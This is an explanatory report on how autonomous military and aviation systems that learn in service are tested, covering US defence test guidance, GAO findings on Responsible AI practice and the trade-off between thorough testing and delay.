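# Testing Autonomous Systems That Learn in Use, and the Trade-off of Thoroughness Against Cost and Delay

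## How autonomous systems are tested and what changes when they learn in use

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a whole task people give it without anyone steering it from moment to moment. Driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, robot submarines and some weapons are examples. Before an army or a company relies on one, testers gather data on how it performs and use the data to judge whether it is fit for its purpose. This process is called test and evaluation.

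Some autonomous systems can learn from what they encounter in service and change their behaviour as a result. This complicates testing because a test result describes the system as it was when it was tested. After a change, someone has to decide how much of the old result still holds, how much to test again, and whether the system may keep working in the meantime. In defence, testing too little or waiting too long can lead to deaths. A weapon that has learned something wrong may hit the wrong people, and a force that waits for new tests may face its enemy with outdated equipment.

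### Two kinds of test and one assumption

Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build a system, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it can carry out its mission. A driverless truck might pass every developmental test of its brakes and sensors but fail an operational test because a tired crew at night cannot tell why it has stopped.

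According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, contractors and the government both carry out developmental tests, while the government carries out operational tests through test organisations in each military department. US law, as published by GovInfo, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. For major programmes, the U.S. Code bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct that test, except in roles they would also fill in combat. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) also requires testers to use trained operators and a system that represents what the factory will deliver, so the results from one tested vehicle can apply to all its copies.

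Parts of this arrangement are changing. GAO reports that in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements. In 2026, GAO found that staff cuts had left the office that oversees operational testing with more work than it could handle. It also reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its testing policies by December.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the traditional sequence of research and testing a "waterfall". Early research comes first, followed by the maker's own tests, developmental testing, operational testing and some follow-up after acceptance, each as a separate stage. The department's test officials say openly that this sequence assumes a system stays static once it is in service and needs no further testing.

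That was never strictly true. Armed forces upgrade their equipment all the time, and the Department of Defense instructs testers to review earlier data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. But people make upgrades knowingly, so there is a date, a list of what they altered, and a new version on which to repeat the tests. A system that learns in service can change without any of these.

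### Four ways a system can change

Suppose a driverless vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches, and its owners want it to do better next time. It can improve in four ways, which differ in what they leave to test.

In a conventional software update, engineers change the instructions. They might add a rule that the vehicle reverses when its wheels turn but it does not move. The new version then stays fixed, and the altered lines give testers some idea of where to look for problems.

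Offline retraining applies to machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples. A team collects recordings of branches, trains a new model away from the field and releases it as a fixed update. Testers again have a fixed version, but they have no short list of altered lines of code to check, since training can change every parameter at once. They also cannot approve the training process and trust every model it produces, because the same training data can produce different models on different runs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, has testers account for this variation.

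With dynamic learning, also called online learning, the model adjusts its own parameters while the vehicle is operating. Engineers can freeze a copy and test it, but the model in the field keeps changing. The Department of Defense introduces dynamic learning in its guidebook as "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that AI researchers usually reserve for AI systems that build more capable successors. The department uses it more modestly, for a component that adapts to its surroundings, and describes the problems as "not yet widespread".

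The remaining way a system can adapt is through stored memory. Its model's parameters stay fixed, but the system saves information to use later, such as a mark on a map where it got stuck or a plain-language note that it consults before planning a route. A register of model versions would show no change, yet the same model can behave differently with a full memory than with an empty one. Testers therefore need to test the model together with its memory, which grows again on the next trip. Inspectors can often read and delete a stored note, which nobody can do with a lesson spread over millions of parameters, but reading the note does not tell them how it will affect the model's behavior.

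| Kind of change | What changes | Who makes the change | Is there a fixed version to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software update | Written instructions | Engineers | Yes, with a list of alterations |
| Offline retraining | Model parameters | Engineers, through training | Yes, but any behaviour may have shifted |
| Dynamic learning | Model parameters | The system, in service | Only a frozen copy, which the fielded system soon leaves behind |
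| Adaptation through stored memory | Stored records | The system, in service | The model is fixed; its memory is not |

How often a system is updated does not determine which row it belongs in. If a fleet uploads its recordings every night and a team trains, checks and releases a new model every morning, the learning is still offline.

### The vehicle that learned to avoid brown

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense gives an example of dynamic learning in which a vehicle gets stuck on downed branches and its decision component adapts to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but the department writes that testers would have to determine whether it was appropriate and how it affects missions on other brown terrain.

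The first question is whether the adaptation was appropriate. Branches stopped the vehicle, and they happened to be brown. Testing it with brown branches proves almost nothing, because it will go round them whether it has learned to avoid branches or anything brown. To tell the two lessons apart, a tester needs cases that separate colour from obstacle, such as green or snow-covered branches and bare brown ground. A vehicle that drives into the green branches and avoids an empty dirt track has learned the colour. It still gets stuck, and it can no longer use good ground. The tester also has to run the earlier version through the same cases to tell which faults are new.

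Testers also need to know which part of the system has changed. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Pentagon's developmental test office, divide a machine's decisions into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. They argue that testers who see only the final behaviour cannot tell which of these went wrong. The vehicle may now classify brown patches as obstacles, or it may still perceive a clear track but assign a higher penalty to crossing it. If perception has changed, everything else that relies on it, including braking, needs testing again. If only the penalty has changed, the effects are probably limited to the choice of route.

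Ploughed fields, dry grass, mud, dead leaves and most deserts are also brown. A tester would want to know whether the vehicle refuses such ground or only prefers something else, and what it does when every route is brown. The tester would also want to know how long its detours are, whether they lead onto the paved road where an enemy would expect it, at what shade the effect begins, and whether the effect persists at dusk. The habit might be harmless in a pine forest but could end the mission in a desert, and a tester who looked for it on a green range in May might find nothing wrong.

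The habit may also be self-reinforcing, because a vehicle that avoids brown ground seldom drives on it and so gathers little of the experience that would correct the habit. Waiting for the vehicle to learn better is therefore a poor plan. Before any of these tests can start, somebody also has to notice the problem, which is hard when the only sign is a slightly longer route on some days.

### Why nobody can test everything

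Testers cannot try every situation a whole system might face, even if the system never learns. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists ten factors of weather that can matter to an autonomous system, eight of terrain, and seven of background and clutter, such as pedestrians and wildlife. If each of these 25 factors had only three settings (low, middle and high), there would be 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, combinations. A simulator that ran one combination every second would need nearly 27,000 years. Some combinations cannot occur, such as lying snow in tropical heat, but ruling out nine in ten would still leave 85 billion, and that count excludes enemy actions and the behaviour of friendly forces. The department estimates that there are billions to trillions of combinations.

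Testers of older equipment faced the same weather and mud, but they had a human operator who noticed ice and slowed down. An autonomous system has to detect the ice itself, so testers have to check that it does.

Engineers have long had two main ways to manage with far fewer tests than there are conditions. The first is to interpolate between test points. If an aircraft is stable at 300 and 400 knots, aerodynamics gives good reason to expect that it is stable at 350. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page explains that this fails for machine learning because no underlying theory connects the test points, and a small change of input can produce a chaotic change of output. The second is to test a random sample of conditions and infer a failure rate for the rest. That requires knowing how often each condition will occur in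 use, and Sparrow and colleagues think those frequencies are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an adversary.

Their objection to sampling is strongest for war, where an enemy deliberately searches for untested cases. It is weaker for a delivery robot that repeats the same few streets, because its past trips are a fair sample of its next ones. The objection does not apply to simple automation. As Sparrow and colleagues point out, an anti-lock brake compares one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, and ordinary testing works well for it.

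Some complex systems can still be acceptable despite the size of the space to be tested. Armed forces field explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, a figure far too small to establish by trial. Sparrow and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous systems. They propose an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Such an argument depends heavily on knowing what the system is.

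### A result with a date on it

The gaps in a fixed system's testing don't change as the system is used, so each new test adds to the evidence from earlier ones. The Department of Defense warns that with dynamic learning, test results give "only a snapshot" of performance and trustworthiness. Each adjustment in effect produces a new version, which would need to be tested again under the same billions of conditions.

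The versions of a system that can arise depend on what it experiences and in what order. Suppose the vehicle encountered only ten kinds of day in service and learned a little from each day. After ten days, there would be ten billion (10¹⁰) possible histories. Many would lead to similar behaviour, but a tester cannot know in advance which ones. Sparrow and colleagues write that it is difficult even to predict what states systems might reach when they modify their function after fielding.

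Learning also means that testing one vehicle no longer covers the whole fleet. Two vehicles that leave the factory identical will differ after one has spent a month in a forest and the other a month in a desert, so each needs its own evidence. However, machines that share a design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once, and a fleet whose vehicles have diverged is less exposed to that risk.

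A snapshot can go out of date through drift or catastrophic forgetting. Drift happens when performance gradually moves away from what is needed because the system or its surroundings have changed. Even a frozen model can drift, for example if the enemy repaints its trucks. Catastrophic forgetting happens when new learning overwrites earlier skills. The Department of Defense sees this as a particular danger when everyday use leaves out rare but highly important situations. For example, a vehicle that spends months on empty roads may lose what its makers taught it about crowds.

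The usual remedy is regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. It suits updates and offline retraining, because the tests can be repeated at each release. Dynamic learning has no such natural point for testing, so somebody has to choose an interval between tests and accept whatever happens within it. Engineers can still choose to freeze a model, which gives it a fixed configuration, so the Pentagon's developmental test office makes too strong a general claim about AI when it writes, on the Department of Defense page, that continuous evolution makes fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past".

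### Thoroughness against cost and delay

More testing finds more faults, but it costs more and delays improvements for the people who need them. The Department of Defense warns that untrustworthy learning components may reach the field, and that burdensome or outdated test processes may make useful ones late and over budget. Forbidding dynamic learning does not solve the problem, because an enemy can exploit the predictable behavior of a system that never adapts.

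There are three main views on how to handle such changes. One is to test every change before use. Another is to field the system quickly and test it in use, while monitoring it closely and keeping a fast way to switch back. The third is to approve a range of changes in advance, through a plan that lists what the maker may later alter and how it will test each alteration. Only changes outside the plan then need a new approval. If every change had to be tested first, the vehicle that had learned to avoid brown ground would go back to its old behaviour until testers cleared the new one. With testing in use, it would keep driving while somebody studied its routes. With a plan approved in advance, the outcome would depend on whether the plan limited how far the vehicle may change its choice of ground.

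## What US defence guidance says about systems that learn after fielding

The US Department of Defense addresses learning in service in non-binding guidebooks for test teams and in directives and manuals that bind its own offices and the armed forces. The guidebooks discuss dynamic learning by name. The binding rules are mostly written for systems that change one version at a time, so testers have to work out for themselves how to apply them to a system that keeps changing.

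The Department of Defense's two most relevant binding documents here are Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09. The manual governs operational tests of AI. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons that choose their own targets and those that attack only targets an operator has chosen.

| Document | Date | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Binding | Design, testing and approval of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
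| Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Binding | Operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, except some kinds of AI |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Advice | Developmental testing of AI |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice | Developmental testing of military machines that act on their own, armed or not |

### Dynamic learning in the 2025 guidebook

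The Department of Defense describes dynamic learning as one of thirteen specific challenges for testers in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Because a system that learns this way can modify its own algorithm while deployed, the department concludes that testers must evaluate how well it adapts during operation.

To test how a vehicle adapts, a tester has to get it stuck on purpose and see what it learns, whereas performance can be measured by driving it over rough ground and counting how often it gets stuck. The tester needs to find out how many bad experiences it takes to change the vehicle's behaviour, whether one freak event can do it, and whether an enemy could stage events to teach the vehicle an exploitable habit. The department states the requirement in a single sentence and sets no standard for what counts as adapting well.

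It then lists five things that may go wrong if testing fails to deal with dynamic learning. Three concern the learning itself: untrustworthy components in the field, drift and catastrophic forgetting. The other two are risks of doing without it: static systems that an enemy can exploit, and useful components held up by "overly burdensome or outdated" test processes.

All five appear under the same heading, so the department counts excessive testing as a failure of testing. This is a notable position for a test office because it means another test is not automatically the safe choice. But the items are not weighted. A programme manager choosing between three more months of trials and immediate release will find the dangers of both on the list, with no indication of which is worse.

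The department also names five conditions that make dynamic learning harder to test:

- The learning component's task is complex and nuanced.
- Its input data vary widely.
- Everyday use leaves out rare but important situations.
- The whole system relies heavily on the component.
- Testers cannot easily repeat earlier tests to see what drift has done.

A component that learns to tune a fuel pump would probably meet none of these conditions, while one that learns which vehicles look hostile could meet all five. But complex tasks and varied data are also the main reasons to use a learning component, since engineers can write fixed rules for simple tasks. Designers have more control over how much the system relies on the component, because they can keep a fixed fallback that works without it.

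The department recommends nine methods for these problems. Continuous testing repeats tests throughout development and use, and post-acceptance testing continues after the armed forces take delivery. Testers can also mix real vehicles with simulated ones, measure the AI model on its own, act as the enemy, record the system's internal decisions, and measure how well people and the machine work together. Run-time assurance adds a simpler, verified monitor that takes over when the system nears a safety limit. An assurance case then combines the resulting evidence.

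The department does not rank the nine or explain which combination would be enough for which system. It also overstates what one of them can do when it writes that continuous testing ensures that changes "do not introduce unintended failures or regressions". Repeated tests can only catch the failures they cover, and no set of tests covers every condition.

Continuous testing is also difficult in practice for a vehicle that adjusts itself on patrol. The method comes from software teams whose tools run automatic tests whenever a programmer submits a change, but when the vehicle changes its own model, there is no submission to start the tests. Somebody has to decide when to copy the model, how to send the copy back over a military radio link, and what the vehicle may do while the tests run. The department recommends real-time monitoring of deployed systems, which would help testers decide when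 to copy the model.

### How much testing is too much

The department does not say how many days, tests or dollars make a process "overly burdensome". It uses the same words, again without a measure, to warn testers in its chapter on missions that change after a system's design is complete. One example there is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy static targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The department expects that when an autonomous system takes on a new role like this, testers will have to prove that it can do so, because there is no operator to make the adaptation.

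A section of the guidebook on writing guidance that will last may explain the omission. In it, the department argues that policy should specify outcomes, decisions and processes instead of particular metrics, because technology soon makes a metric outdated and people start to aim for it or get around it. The department cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the department required testers to clear every update within thirty days, for example, programmes might combine ten updates into one or label a large change as small.

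This is a good argument against a fixed limit, but a weak one against keeping records. A test office could record how long each renewed test took, what it cost and whether it found a fault that would have mattered in use. After fifty updates, the office would know which tests had never found such a fault. These records would give people some basis for checking whether a test was "overly burdensome", without requiring anyone to meet a target.

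The department says it is crucial that adoption does not run so far ahead of written guidance that the armed forces deploy systems before the department can test them. It also says that slow guidance must not cause the United States to lose parity with its adversaries or dominance over them. Old rules can fail in new conditions. In missile defence, for example, a rule that requires a human to take part in the decision may not protect human judgment, because an incoming missile may leave the operator too little time to exercise it. The operator may then fail to respond, or may simply trust the machine.

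The department writes that policymakers, developers and testers should therefore review guidance together as technology changes, instead of reacting afterwards. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide whether to delay a useful learning component if it is ready before the guidance for testing it. Elsewhere in the guidebook, the department acknowledges the same tension between the speed and the quality of testing. It says the conflict gets worse when updates arrive weekly or even daily, and a component that learns in service may change far more often than that.

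The department admits that current policy "does not always support" continuous testing and that contracts may not provide for it. It also says it may be optimistic to assume that contractor tests, developmental tests, operational tests and operator training can merge efficiently into one process. According to the Military.com article *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO concluded in December 2025 that two of the department's engineering policies describe no specific processes for applying leading practices to testing. The military departments' own test policies generally did not describe them either.

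Some of the guidebook's most promising ways to cut repeated testing are missing from its advice on dynamic learning. One is code isolation, in which engineers separate safety-critical software from the rest so that changes to the rest need only a short test. The department presents this as a way to test most software changes quickly, but it doesn't list dynamic learning among the problems code isolation addresses, which are testing across a system's life, exploitable vulnerabilities and safety. In its table of methods and challenges, the department also leaves the dynamic learning entry blank for task-based certification, which approves a system for one task at a time, and for performance growth curves, which chart a system's performance during development.

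It gives no reason for these gaps, though there are plausible ones. Code isolation stops a software fault from spreading to other software, but a learned habit can cause harm through the vehicle's behaviour. A vehicle that has learned to prefer paved roads may drive into an ambush even though its braking code is untouched. Approval for a task assumes that the system will still be able to do it next month, but catastrophic forgetting can take that ability away. Isolation could still help engineers confine learning to one component, so that testers would know where to look.

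### What the testing manual requires

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 is binding, but it leaves out much of the AI most likely to learn in service. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from how well they turn out. Nor does it apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or to "other advanced types of AI". The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature.

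This is a large exclusion for dynamic learning. A vehicle on patrol has nobody to supply the right answers. Its feedback comes from outcomes such as getting stuck, and learning from such outcomes is reinforcement learning or something close to it. The driverless vehicle that learns to avoid brown ground may therefore fall outside the manual. It would still need an operational test under the department's general instruction, but its testers would lack the procedures that the department wrote for AI.

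The manual excludes generative AI from its scope but still has testers plan for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. Generative AI is already in military use or development. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 GAO report, examined projects that included agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks and usually relies on generative models.

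Where the manual applies, programme managers must set the criteria that will trigger new operational tests once the system is in service. Each test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or surroundings that may require more testing. The strategy must also list the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as the system gains new sensors or data and as the threat changes.

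The department lets each programme define its own triggers. That makes sense because the manual covers both submarines and image-recognition software, and no single trigger would suit them all. But the people who set the triggers also answer for the programme's budget and schedule, which gives them a reason to set the triggers high. The Pentagon's operational test office provides some check by reviewing and approving the test documents for programmes on its oversight list.

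The manual also requires test plans to state when, how and how often models learn, including whether they learn during test events. Testers must then identify what further testing is needed, track versions of both the data and the models, and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier results. With dynamic learning, models may learn continuously, so the record is useful only if it includes regular copies of each vehicle's model.

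The department wants testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, so that a system cannot be trained on the data used to test it. But a vehicle that learns while it works may also learn from the test itself. By the fifth run on the same route, testers are measuring a vehicle that has already had four runs to learn from. They can avoid this by freezing a copy of the system for each run or by keeping unused routes in reserve. Because a frozen copy does not learn, testers who use one have to test the learning separately.

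Once the system is in the field, test organisations must support monitoring that can raise an alert or disengage the system, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. The manual also requires "timely detection of data drift", meaning a change in the system's inputs, but does not define "timely". A system that learns can get worse even if its inputs stay the same, so monitoring only the inputs could miss the problem. Another provision partly addresses this by having testers support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness that result from model drift as well as from deliberate updates.

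Going back to an earlier version is a bigger loss for a learning system than for ordinary software, because it discards useful learning along with the fault. If a vehicle has spent three months learning to cross snow and has also wrongly learned to avoid brown ground, restoring the old model removes both behaviours. Its crew may hesitate to do that in winter, when they need it to cross snow. Saving copies frequently would reduce the loss, provided that somebody can tell when the vehicle began avoiding brown ground.

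### When a weapon changes after its tests

Directive 3000.09 covers only armed systems. An unarmed supply vehicle is outside it, although the Department of Defense's test officials recommend its principles for all autonomous systems. Section 3, on testing, does not mention machine learning. Its general rule is that after initial operational testing "any further changes to the system" will undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

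Read literally, "any further changes" includes whatever a weapon learns in service, so every adjustment would need some form of test. But the word "appropriate" leaves the amount of testing open, and the head of the operational test office directs how the rule is applied. Under the text, an official could accept an automatic check that takes a few seconds or demand a new field trial.

The rule's stated purpose is also narrow, because it concerns only critical safety features. A weapon that has learned to avoid brown ground may be unable to cross a desert but still brake, hold fire and shut down exactly as before. To detect that problem, testers would also have to assess the weapon's effectiveness, which the manual covers more fully.

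The directive has more detailed rules for "operating states". Each new or revised operating state needs additional testing, as the operational test office directs. A change in how the system moves from one state to another may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. The directive's glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which can be read in two very different ways. If the states are broad modes such as patrol, search and attack, a weapon could learn a great deal without entering a new one, and these rules would never apply. If the state includes the numbers inside a learning model, every small adjustment would create a new state and testing would never end. Neither reading is workable, so the test office has to choose a definition between the two for each weapon.

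Under a separate rule, a modified weapon needs senior officials' approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the original approval. It must then repeat both reviews required for that approval, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials conduct each review: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an under secretary responsible for either research or acquisition.

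This wording suits gradual learning in one respect, because the comparison is between the modified weapon and the version officials approved, rather than the previous version. Many small changes can therefore add up to a substantial difference even if no single change would count as one. Someone still has to keep the approved version and make the comparison.

Much also depends on the scope of the first approval. If officials approve a weapon against one type of radar in one region, a learned change in what it attacks will quickly take it outside that approval. If they approve a weapon that adapts its search pattern within stated limits, much of its later learning may stay within the approval. The directive does not forbid the broader approval, which would come close to approving a range of changes in advance. It also does not define "substantially". A working group can advise on whether a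 weapon needs senior approval, but only if the service or agency responsible for the weapon asks.

The timing of the new reviews does not suit dynamic learning. The department requires them before formal development and again before fielding, which makes sense for a new model that a contractor is still building. A weapon that learns in service is already in the field when it begins to differ from its approved version. The directive does not specify whether the weapon must then stop operating, return to that version or continue operating during the review.

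The directive also requires reviewing officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Testing every correction at length would work against that requirement, because the faulty version might stay in use until the test ended. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never fires. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

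The United States has been more explicit about learning in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an international text that creates no legal duties. By the time of the guidebook, 58 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not. As the Department of Defense summarises it, leaders should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that "self-learning or continuously updating" military systems have not lost critical safety features. The declaration's wording is close to that of Section 3, but it names learning systems and suggests monitoring them.

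The department last reissued the directive in January 2023. In its 2025 guidebook, it still relied on that version and presented it as a model of durable policy because the 2012 original had needed so few changes. The Pentagon plans to revise its testing policies and may issue newer rules, so anyone applying the manual or the directive should check for a later version.

### How far programmes follow the department's AI guidelines

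GAO's October 2026 report provides the best recent evidence on practice. It covers Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, rather than dynamic learning in particular. But one of the six Responsible AI principles calls for monitoring, and the rules about drift and reversion also depend on monitoring.

GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the six principles. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, which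 may be a good sign because it shows that those teams had looked for risks.

These numbers are too small to give a rate for the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI to GAO as of February 2026. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and an official who does not know about monitoring may have a colleague who does. Still, monitoring requires engineers to build in sensors, data links and storage, and adding these after deployment will be slow and expensive if nobody has planned for them.

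The principles have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The division that promotes them had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the same GAO report. Officials blamed other priorities. Air Force staff building their own oversight system had trouble finding out what other parts of the department were doing.

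GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and meeting schedule and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

The department's leaders have taken a clearer position on speed than the guidebook. In January 2026 the department issued a strategy that, according to GAO, seeks to prioritise speed in AI development. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a speech that month that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO's auditors also want the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, but they see responsible development as a way to achieve this, because soldiers are more likely to use a system they have reason to trust. If a unit leaves a new vehicle in the depot because nobody can say what the vehicle has learned, the unit gains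 nothing from receiving it early.

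## The case for testing every change before use

On the strictest view, any system that has changed is untested. The old version stays in use until testers have checked the new one. If a system can learn by itself, its owners keep that ability switched off until somebody finds a way to test it. Civil aviation authorities come closest to this position. In defence, the nearest equivalent is the rule in Directive 3000.09 that any further change to a weapon needs appropriate testing.

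The argument for testing every change is that nobody can infer a system's behavior after a learned change from its behavior before that change, that some failures are permanent, and that developers and users under pressure understate risk.

### Why earlier results may not carry over

In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace each part of the code to a requirement. If they rewrite the code that dims the cabin lights, they can use the trace to justify not repeating most of the brake tests. Machine learning breaks these links, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024). A neural network, a model made up of many simple calculations, may have thousands of parameters, and engineers cannot match them to the aircraft's requirements. When training changes those parameters, engineers cannot isolate the few that matter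 for one function and show that the rest are unchanged.

Testers also cannot safely infer how a system will behave in an untried case from its behavior in similar cases they have tried, so a strict tester treats every scenario as untested after the model changes.

A vehicle that has forded a stream a thousand times will probably ford it again after making one tiny adjustment to its model. But testers cannot easily say how probable that is, or which other skills the adjustment may have damaged. Whether this uncertainty is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure.

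### When a failure is permanent

An engineer who discovers a bad update can often restore the previous version within minutes and learn from the mistake. Neither step can undo an aircraft crash that the update has already caused or help the people killed in it.

Whether a test is worth the delay depends on how much harm a fault could do, as well as how likely the fault is. Suppose a learned change has a 99 per cent chance of being an improvement worth one unit of benefit a week, and a 1 per cent chance of hiding a fault. A perfect test would take a week to show which it is. If the fault would do one unit of harm before the crew noticed it and switched back, using the change immediately is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 units on average, and waiting for the test would forgo that benefit. If the fault would kill the crew, and their deaths count as a loss of 1,000 units, immediate use is worth 0.99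 − 10 = −9.01 units. With the same 1 per cent chance of a fault, the test becomes worth waiting for once the possible loss exceeds 99 units.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the general form of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a decision is irreversible and better information will arrive later, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both choices open.

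In aviation, the worst failures also have to be so rare that experience in service would reveal a problem too late. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone site 120magl, describes AI rules proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which define "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly that many hours. If learning in service made a catastrophic failure ten times as likely as that limit, the fleet would still average about 33 years between failures, and its operators could easily believe the aircraft were safe.

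Test flights could not detect such a change either, so aviation authorities, like armed forces with explosives, rely heavily on analysis and on evidence of how engineers designed and checked a system. In aviation, "testing every change" means producing new safety evidence for each one, only some of which comes from flight tests.

The argument from permanent failure also depends on waiting being safe. An airline with a doubtful update can keep the old version or ground the aircraft, which costs money and annoys passengers. An army under attack may not be able to wait safely. If its missile-defence system cannot recognise a new kind of missile, people may die during another month of tests, and that harm is as permanent as the harm from a faulty update. The argument is therefore strongest where the old version is safe enough to keep using, as it usually is in civil aviation.

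### Who decides that a change is small

Somebody has to judge whether a change is large enough to need new tests, and the people who know the change best often have reasons to call it small. The best-known recent case is Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, whose MCAS software could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA did not fully reflect this increase. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In its 2020 report, the US House transportation committee blamed production pressure, among other causes, and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA.

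Engineers changed MCAS, which did not learn, deliberately and could have described the change in a sentence, yet it still escaped proper review. When a vehicle changes its own model on patrol, there may be no engineer who knows of a change to report. People who favour strict testing therefore want a rule that applies to every change, even if someone considers it minor.

Pressure can distort testers' judgment too. A test official who clears a faulty update may have to answer for a crash, but few people will blame an official for a useful update that arrives six months late. Developers' interest in the result is therefore a good reason to have independent testers, but it does not show that the testers' estimate of the risk is right.

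### The 50 issues that reviewers had missed

A 2023 hazard analysis of an aircraft controlled by a neural network found 50 more safety-critical issues after the mandated reviews were complete, and it led to 49 changes in the test procedure. This is some evidence that official reviews can miss many serious problems.

A hazard analysis is a systematic search, done largely on paper, for ways a system could cause harm. One method, which the Department of Defense recommends for autonomous systems, is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts draw a diagram of everything that gives commands in the system, including people, computers and ground stations. For each command, they ask what would happen if it came too early, too late, at the wrong moment or not at all. They then work out what could lead to each dangerous case and write requirements to prevent it. STPA can find dangers that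 arise when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes preparations for flight tests in which a neural network would control a full-scale aircraft while a run-time assurance system kept it within safety limits. The US Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work. The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify possible accidents, unsafe commands and the scenarios behind them, then turned these into safety requirements. According to the paper, nobody had previously applied STPA to a neural network controller combined with run-time assurance. The researchers left operations with more wingman aircraft and a wider range of conditions for later work.

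The count of 50 shows that an aircraft can pass its required reviews and still have safety-critical problems that a different method will find. It does not show how many of the 50 would have led to an accident. Analysts can count one problem as one issue or as five, depending on how finely they divide it. Without a similar second analysis of a conventional aircraft, nobody can tell how much the neural network contributed to the result.

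The case provides even less evidence about learning in service, because it does not compare an aircraft before and after learning. It also casts doubt on repeating the official reviews after each change, because if they missed 50 issues the first time, they could miss the same ones again. A better method of analysis may improve safety more than repeating the old one.

### What the FAA means by learned and learning AI

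In its roadmap, the FAA divides AI into two kinds. "Learned AI" stays fixed in operation, and engineers train it and show that it is safe before anyone uses it. "Learning AI" continues to change in operation, so it covers what defence testers call dynamic learning. The FAA avoids the more common terms "offline" and "online" learning because people might think they refer to an internet connection.

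The makers of learned AI can still improve it by retraining it offline, provided that each new version goes through safety assurance, the FAA's term for all the work that justifies accepting a risk. The FAA sees an advantage in frequent updates, since data from service reveals faults quickly and shows how urgent they are. But it also says that safety assurance limits how often new versions can come out.

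The FAA writes that for learning AI, "it is not possible to qualify each version". Safety assurance would instead have to cover the learning process or the system's operating environment. The FAA suggests this may require new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

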